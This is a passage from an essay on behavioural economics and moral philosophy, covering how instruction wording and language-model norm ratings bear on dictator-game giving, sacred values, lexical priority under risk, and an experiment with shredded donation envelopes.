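*Self-interested behaviour as a social norm* (2020) also attributes such effects to expectations. The experimenters described a prisoner's dilemma in individualist, collectivist or neutral terms, and tested the results against Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. They concluded that the wording affected choices by prompting norms, not by helping people understand the game or making them prefer one action.

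The belief explanation is plausible for the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't explain every effect of wording. Wording also changes choices in the dictator and trade-off games, where the person deciding doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do.

Words may also change what people believe others *approve of*. A dictator might give more when the instructions say "donate" because the word suggests that others, or the experimenter, expect generosity. In Krupka and Weber's function, this raises the norm score of giving but leaves norm sensitivity unchanged, so we could describe it as a change in either utility or beliefs. It is more useful to ask whose standard has changed. To test this, experimenters could ask one group for their own views, have another group guess others' views using Krupka and Weber's matching method, and repeat both with different wording. If only the guesses change,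 the words work through social norms, and if people's own views change too, the words also affect personal norms.

### Choosing the language in advance

An economist who is free to choose the language can fit any behaviour, for example by including a separate statement for every set of instructions. Freely choosing the outcomes allows the same.

Coarse languages don't avoid this problem, because someone has to set the boundaries between categories. Bjorndahl and colleagues explain Allais's puzzle by supposing that people treat a 10% and an 11% chance as the same. They admit that the boundaries look rather arbitrary, and that people might well separate the two chances if they also saw gambles with chances of 10.1% and 10.9%. They call for research on where the boundaries come from. Their lottery example has a similar weakness, because it implies that nobody will buy a second ticket, but many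 people buy one every week. Bjorndahl and colleagues reply that people may treat each week's ticket as a separate purchase. That may be true, but the reply also shows how easily we can adjust the description once we know what people did.

If an economist fixes the language beforehand, the theory rules out many preferences. A buyer whose language describes both $20,000 and $20,050 as "about $20,000" can't prefer one to the other, so a single well-tested preference between them would refute the assumption that the buyer uses that language.

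The GPT-4 study partly meets this standard, because the scores came from the instructions, not the dictators' choices, and one formula covered every experiment. A stricter test would estimate the effect of ΔS in some experiments and use it to predict behaviour in others. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) have made such a test easier by publishing 106 sets of dictator-game instructions as a benchmark for how well language models predict human giving.

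### What a language model's rating measures

GPT-4's scores are predictions, based on patterns in text, of how people would answer a survey. They don't directly measure anyone's moral views, but they can be useful if they match people's real answers, which researchers can check by asking people. Dametto, Combs and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for three newer models, using words for social identities, behaviours and settings in English, French and German. But a model that accurately predicts how people rate single words may still be wrong about an action in a particular game, so researchers need human ratings of the actions as the instructions describe them.

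Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, show that without a sample of human measurements, researchers can't tell how large a model's errors are, and that apparently harmless choices of model or prompt can greatly change the final estimates. The three changes of prompt in the GPT-4 study hardly affected its main estimate, which is reassuring, but all of them used the same model.

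Most of the 12 articles also appeared years before GPT-4, so it may have learned from texts reporting the experiments' results. Its scores would then partly reflect what dictators did, and the correlation with behaviour would be less impressive. Experimenters can avoid this by writing new instructions and recording the model's scores before anyone plays.

The way companies train these models could introduce another bias. A base model learns only to predict text. Developers then usually train it further on human judgements of its answers, which produces an "aligned" model. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. The base model predicted people's choices better in 213 comparisons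 and the aligned model in 22. But in one-shot games, aligned models predicted choices better about four times as often as base models did, and they also did better in the first round of the longer games. They conclude that the extra training makes models predict behaviour that people endorse, and that these predictions are less accurate once players start to retaliate and return favours.

GPT-4 may be well suited to this task because it is an aligned model and the dictator game is a one-shot game. A tendency to favour approved behaviour could even help in estimating a norm score, which is supposed to represent what people approve of. The same tendency would be a problem if researchers used the model to predict how much people will actually give, because most people approve of sharing equally but far fewer do it.

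## Moral limits that money cannot offset

Adding a norm score to the value of money gives every wrong a price, whether the score comes from a survey or a language model. Suppose telling a lie lowers someone's utility by 4 units and each dollar adds 1. They will tell the lie for any bribe above $4. Doubling their norm sensitivity raises the price to $8 but doesn't remove it. The same is true of any finite moral penalty, as long as the value of money can grow without limit.

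Krupka and Weber's estimates imply a very low price for violating a norm. With their weights of 0.656 for a dollar and 1.858 for a point of norm score, moving from the highest possible score to the lowest lowers utility by 3.716 units, which about $5.66 would offset. That figure describes average behaviour when dividing $10, so it tells us little about perjury. The price also rises if each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. If utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, for example, someone with $50,000 would need about $2.7 million to commit a wrong that lowers utility by 4 units, but that price is still finite.

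Some people say there are things they wouldn't do for any amount of money. If they are right about themselves, no function of this kind can describe them.

### Refusing to sell a wedding ring

Psychologists use the terms "protected values" and "sacred values" for things that people refuse to trade, especially for money. In *The semantic side of decision making*, Medin, Schwartz and colleagues (1999) asked 18 students to imagine being married and able to swap their wedding ring for an identical one plus up to $1 million. Sixteen said that no amount would be enough, and the other two wanted $100,000 and $1 million. Refusals were significantly less common in another group, which was told only that the ring was a gold ring.

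Someone who makes the swap ends up with an identical ring and more money, so the objection must be to the exchange itself. One student called it "a betrayal". Medin and colleagues point out that losing the ring by accident would mean something very different.

These refusals were conditional, however. When asked when they would trade the ring, students often mentioned paying for a needed operation or their children's college. A million dollars would pay for either. Someone who refuses the million but would trade the ring to pay for an operation objects to selling it for profit, and does not value it above everything that money can buy.

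In another scenario, a developer offered to swap the student's land for a similar plot nearby and pay for the move. Students chose how much extra money they would need, from nothing to $1 million, or said that no amount was high enough. The share who refused any amount depended on the land's history and the developer's plans. It was 20% if the land had been in the family for two years and 45% if it had been in the family for 100 years. It was 38% if the developer planned a shopping mall and 27% if the plan was for a children's hospital.

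All these choices were hypothetical, so people who refused a million dollars gave up no money. Even a real refusal would show only that the person's price was above the sum offered, and no experimenter can offer every sum.

Experimenters can still test whether offering money has the effect predicted by a model with a fixed moral cost. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment by Tenbrunsel and Messick in which mild penalties for not cooperating made people cooperate less. If the moral cost of not cooperating had stayed the same, a penalty could only have encouraged cooperation. Other measures suggested that people saw the decision as ethical without a penalty and as a business decision with one, so the penalty may have reduced the moral cost.

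Brain scans add little to this. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* found that supporters of the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba had less activity in a region associated with deliberate control when they made decisions about sacred values. This is consistent with their weighing costs and benefits less, but it doesn't show whether a larger offer would have changed their minds. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, cautions that the most direct studies of this kind chose participants for their extreme views.

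There is good evidence that people resist some trades for money, and that assigning each wrong a single price describes them badly. The evidence that anyone has a limit nothing could outweigh is much weaker. But many moral theories contain such limits, and a general model of choice should be able to represent someone who follows one.

### Infinite costs

A model can represent a moral limit by giving the forbidden act a utility of minus infinity, so that no finite bribe can make up for it. This works when people know exactly what their acts will lead to, but fails if there is any risk.

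*How to Model Lexical Priority* (Martin Smith, 2025) describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but they carry a 20%, 1% and 1-in-100-million chance of a fatal reaction. The doctor should clearly choose the third. But if a death has a utility of minus infinity, so does any chance of one, because infinity multiplied by a small probability is still infinite. All three medicines would then have the same expected utility, and the doctor would have no reason to prefer the safest.

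If killing someone has a utility of minus infinity, then any risk of killing someone, however small, also outweighs every finite benefit. Driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend carries a very small chance of killing someone, so the drive has an expected utility of minus infinity too. If staying at home carried no such risk, no number of relieved headaches could justify the drive.

### Comparing the moral value first

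Lexical priority avoids the first of these problems. We assign each outcome two numbers, one for the higher value and one for everything else. We compare the first numbers, and look at the second only if the first are equal, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. Suppose the first number is −1 for a lie and 0 for the truth, and the second is money. Telling the truth for nothing is (0, 0) and lying for a million dollars is (−1, 1,000,000), so telling the truth ranks higher, and it would do so however much the lie paid.

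Under risk, we take the expected value of each number separately. If a death makes the first number −1, its expected values for the three medicines are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor chooses the third. But the second problem remains. Even a tiny risk of death makes the first number negative, so the drive to the pharmacy still counts as worse than any number of headaches.

This ranking violates the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose someone prefers earning $100 honestly to getting nothing, and prefers getting nothing to telling a lie. Continuity requires that they also prefer a gamble between the $100 and the lie to getting nothing, if the chance of the lie is small enough. If honesty has lexical priority, they reject every such gamble, however small the chance of the lie.

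Violating continuity is not obviously irrational, since someone who refuses to trade honesty for any amount of money would naturally reject the axiom. Lee-Stronach drops it for this reason in *Morality Under Risk* (2018), which defends moral theories that contain absolute prohibitions.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that lexical priority can also be impossible to represent with a single utility function, even when there is no risk. Suppose honesty and money both vary continuously, and any gain in honesty outweighs any amount of money. At each level of honesty, having $1 must have a higher utility than having nothing, which leaves a gap between the two utilities. The gaps for different levels can't overlap, because everything at a higher level of honesty must have a higher utility than everything at a lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so each level needs a fraction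 of its own. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so no function can assign a real number to each option and preserve the person's order of preference, even though those preferences are complete and have no cycles.

If honesty has only two levels, an ordinary utility function can describe someone who never knowingly lies for money. Let *m* dollars have a utility of m/(1 + m), which is always less than 1, and subtract 1 for a lie. Every honest option then has a utility of at least 0, and every lie has a utility below 0.

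### A limit on the value of money

This function puts an upper limit on the value of money, so no payment can offset a lie that is certain. But a person who maximizes expected utility would still risk lying for enough money. Someone who would refuse a million dollars to tell a lie would accept any amount over $1 for an act with a 50% chance of turning out to be one. If the disutility of a lie were raised to 1,000, no amount of money would justify a risk of 0.1% or more.

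The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a similar approach to killing. Suppose the utility of saving lives is at most 100, however many people are saved, and killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never permissible, but an act with a risk of just under 10% of doing so could be, if it saved enough lives.

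This may be the simplest way to combine an absolute prohibition with ordinary decision theory. It allows us to drive to the pharmacy and assigns larger penalties to violating stricter prohibitions. The disadvantage is that the upper limit also affects choices unrelated to the prohibition. Someone who has already saved enough people to approach the upper limit of 100 would give almost no weight to saving a thousand more, and would refuse to risk what they had achieved even at excellent odds.

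### The two skiers

Modelers can also remove forbidden acts before comparing the rest, as in Bossert and Suzumura's model of norms. Philosophers call a rule that excludes acts in this way a side constraint. A bribe to break the rule has no effect on someone who follows it, because they don't consider the forbidden act. They may still maximize utility among the remaining acts.

Side constraints also have to cover acts that only might be wrong. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) considers three ways to do this. A constraint could rule out every act with any chance of being wrong, but this would forbid almost everything, since almost any act might break a promise we have forgotten. It could rule out only acts that are certain to be wrong, but very few acts are. Or it could rule out acts whose risk of being wrong exceeds a threshold, such as 5%.

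Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a well-known problem for thresholds. Two skiers are descending a mountain by different routes, and each is about to trigger an avalanche that would kill a different group of ten people. We can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Suppose we may shoot someone who is trying to kill others, but may never shoot someone who is unaware of the danger. We think each skier has an independent 4% chance of being unaware.

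With a threshold of 5%, we may shoot the first skier, whatever we do about the second, and we may shoot the second, whatever we do about the first. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, or 7.84%.

This is above the threshold, so we may not shoot both.

One reply is to judge each shot separately, so that two permissible shots remain permissible together. But if a marksman could kill both skiers with one bullet, that single act would carry a 7.84% risk and so would be wrong. It's hard to believe that the number of bullets determines whether killing both skiers is permissible.

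Another reply is to keep a running total of the risks a person takes. On this view, we may shoot either skier, but after shooting one we may not shoot the other. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose the chance of innocence in each conviction is just below 0.005%, a thousandth of the 5% threshold. After about 1,000 convictions, the total risk of having convicted an innocent person would pass 5%, and the courts would have to stop. If each juror instead kept their own total, a juror who had once convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence would need to be about 99% sure in the next trial, while a new juror would need to be only 95% sure.

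Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately. Neither skier has more than a 4% chance of being wrongly shot, so we may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two. Their view also fits criminal justice, where courts set a standard of proof for each defendant although they know they will sometimes convict innocent people.

But Huemer shows that a risk limit applied to each person separately can permit far worse acts than it forbids. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. The limit forbids the shooting but allows the destruction of the city, because each resident of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed.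 The skiers' problem can also return if one person faces several separate risks.

Some philosophers limit the absolute prohibition to intended harm. The prohibition then doesn't apply to the drive to the pharmacy, since the driver doesn't intend to hit anyone, but the case of the skiers remains unresolved because the shooter intends to kill them and is unsure only whether they are innocent.

The problem also arises without prohibitions. Huemer imagines a donor who believes that creating a great work of art is worth more than any improvement to lives that are barely worth living. Two artists each need $10,000, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the donor's threshold for support. Judged separately, each gift should go to the poor instead. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is above the threshold, so the donor should support both.

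Thresholds may still be useful as rough rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a proposal by Sven Ove Hansson that we may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. This could explain, without a percentage threshold, why we may drive near each other's homes, though someone would still have to decide which systems are equitable.

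### Ignoring very small risks

Lee-Stronach argues that critics blame absolute prohibitions for problems that come from a particular way of representing those prohibitions. One alternative combines lexical priority with ignoring tiny risks. If we ignore any risk of death below 1 in 5 million, for example, a short drive with a smaller risk doesn't count as a threat to human life, so we may take it to relieve a headache. Barrington (2022) calls this strategy "discounting" in *Deontological decision theory*. According to Martin Smith, Lee-Stronach lets the cutoff vary with the moral stakes and the time available to decide.

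The difficulty is deciding what counts as one risk. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills, one poisoned and the rest painkillers. The risk of giving a friend the poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, so we may ignore it. If ten pills are poisoned, the risk is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if we count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, we have ten risks of 1 in 10 million and may ignore them all. Whether we may hand over a pill then depends on how we describe the outcomes, although the friend is equally likely to die either way.

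Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently *abnormal* rather than sufficiently improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive usually requires something unusual to happen. Picking a poisoned pill does not, because it is as normal as picking any other. If an outcome is only as abnormal as its most normal version, dividing it into smaller outcomes can't make all of them ignorable. This solves the pill problem, but people may disagree more often about what is normal than about what is probable.

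Ignoring tiny risks doesn't help with the skiers either, since a 4% risk of killing an innocent person is not tiny. If we give absolute priority to not killing innocent people and don't ignore this risk, we must let both avalanches happen and twenty people die. If we raise the cutoff to 5% so that we can ignore the 4% risk, the original problem returns.

Huemer's own solution gives each wrong a large but finite weight and multiplies it by the probability that the act is wrong. If shooting an innocent person has a weight of W, shooting each skier counts as 0.04W against the act, and shooting both counts as 0.08W, whether with one bullet or two. If saving ten people outweighs shooting one skier, saving twenty outweighs shooting both. The drawback is that a large enough benefit can again justify any wrong, though the weight could be so large that only preventing a catastrophe would be enough.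 This matters more for moral theory than for predicting behaviour. Finite weights usually predict behaviour well enough, because someone who would commit a wrong for $10 billion and someone who would not do it for any sum would make the same choices in any affordable experiment.

### Whether decision theory can represent duty

These problems are part of a wider question about whether decision theory favours consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of an act determine whether it is right. The main alternative, deontology, holds that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to the best outcome.

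Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories but has more trouble with others. A rule against killing that allows an exception when 1,000 lives are at stake is easy to represent. We include the act in the outcome, so that "I killed someone" differs from "someone died", and give killing 1,000 times the disutility of letting someone die. A rule without exceptions requires one of the less standard methods above. They conclude that decision theory isn't exclusively consequentialist, but isn't necessarily neutral between moral theories either.

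Another question is whether a model that recommends the right acts also captures the reasons for them. Someone may keep a promise because they gave their word, without weighing the alternatives. A utility function can assign a high number to keeping the promise and predict the choice correctly, but the number doesn't explain why promises matter. This is a minor loss if we only want to predict choices in familiar situations, but a larger one in new situations, where we need to know the person's reason to judge whether it still applies.

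Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, is more optimistic. He treats utility as a measure of how strongly moral reasons support an outcome, and those reasons can include duties and rights as well as good results. But he thinks deontologists must reject the usual arguments for maximizing expected utility. One such argument is that maximizing expected utility produces the most utility in the long run, which would not persuade someone who thinks good ends don't always justify the means.

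Another relies on axioms that deontologists may not accept. Lazar gives an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. We may play golf rather than save a drowning child at great risk to ourselves, since morality doesn't require such a sacrifice. We may also break an appointment to save the child at that risk, but we may not break it to play golf. If we may choose one act over another exactly when its utility is at least as high, golf must have at least as much utility as the rescue, and the rescue at least as much as keeping the appointment. Golf would then have at least as much utility as keeping the appointment, so we could break the appointment to play golf. No single set of utilities can therefore represent all three judgements in this way.

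The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem about luck. Suppose someone drives recklessly past a child but doesn't hit anyone. A deontologist may think the driver wronged the child, although the same drive would have been innocent if it had carried no risk. But in standard expected utility theory, the utility of an outcome can't depend on how likely other outcomes were. We could add "having taken a reckless risk" to the description of the outcome, provided we said in advance which risks are reckless.

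### Gifts in a shredded envelope

Economists can also test whether people care about doing their duty apart from its consequences. Chen and Schonger (2022) did this in *Social preferences or sacred values* by varying the probability that a gift would take effect.

Suppose a dictator has 20 francs and decides how much to give to charity, but the decision takes effect only with probability p. Otherwise the charity receives a fixed amount, whatever the dictator chose. A dictator who cares only about consequences should choose the same gift for every value of p above zero. If p falls from 100% to 10%, the expected cost of giving another franc and the expected good it does both fall to a tenth. Chen and Schonger prove this for anyone who prefers gambles that make better outcomes more likely, even if they don't maximize expected utility. The result therefore covers altruism, inequality aversion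 and concern for what the recipient will think. Homo moralis should not change the gift either, because a lower p reduces the real and imagined payoffs alike.

A duty to give is different because a person can fulfil it by making the decision, whether or not the money reaches the charity. Suppose a dictator values each franc at 1 unit and feels a duty to give 10 francs, with a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the shortfall. If the decision takes effect with probability p, the best gift is

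10 − 5p francs.

This dictator gives about 5.3 francs when p, the probability that the decision counts, is 15/16, and 9.1 francs when p is 3/16. The dictator gives more when p is low because giving then costs less on average, while the duty to give is just as strong.

Chen and Schonger recruited 71 people for their laboratory experiment, each of whom could give up to 20 Swiss francs to Doctors Without Borders. The participants wrote their choices on paper and sealed them in envelopes. A public random draw then determined which envelopes the experimenters would open and which they would shred unread, so nobody else could learn what was in a shredded envelope. The table shows the average share given.

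| Charity receives if the envelope is shredded | 15/16 chance of being opened | 3/16 chance of being opened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 40% |
| The full 20 francs | 20% | 34% |

Overall, people gave 25% when their choice would probably count and 38% when it probably wouldn't. The second row rules out the explanation that they wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average. If they had, they would have given more as p fell when shredding left the charity with nothing, but less when shredding gave it everything. They gave more in both cases.

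With only 71 participants, the evidence for this effect was fairly weak. The effect was significant only at the 10% level in the main regression, though a test comparing medians gave p = 0.04. An online experiment with 902 people found the same pattern. Participants gave 18% when their choice was certain to count and 27% when it had a 1% chance of counting, and the effect of probability was significant at the 5% level. The experimenters could see every choice online, so some participants may have wanted to impress them. Participants spent about the same time deciding whatever the probability, which counts against the idea that they thought less carefully when their choice was less likely to count.

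These results are hard to explain by concern for consequences alone, but they don't prove that people acted out of duty. Donors know what they wrote even if the experimenters shred it, so they may have taken a cheap opportunity to think well of themselves. Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from duty in theory, but shredding the decisions doesn't show which of the two motivated donors. Warm glow from choosing to give would produce the same pattern.

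The experiment also can't detect people for whom duty has lexical priority. They would fulfil it however likely giving was to cost them money, and Chen and Schonger prove that their choices should not change either. So the people who gave more when giving was less likely to cost them anything were weighing duty, or something like it, against money, and for them, at least, money seems able to offset the moral motive.

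Andreoni and Bernheim found the opposite in their dictator game, where people became less generous when chance might replace their decision, because chance gave them an excuse. Chen and Schonger's donors lacked that excuse because they had no recipient to hide their choices from, and everyone knew which envelopes the experimenters had opened.

If the effect is real, it also matters for other experiments. To save money, experimenters often pay out only a random sample of people's choices. This makes it cheaper to do the right thing and could make people look more moral than they are. Vanberg, for example, paid only one participant in 20 when he repeated the white-lie experiment, so even his low estimate of how many senders dislike lying for its own sake may be too high.
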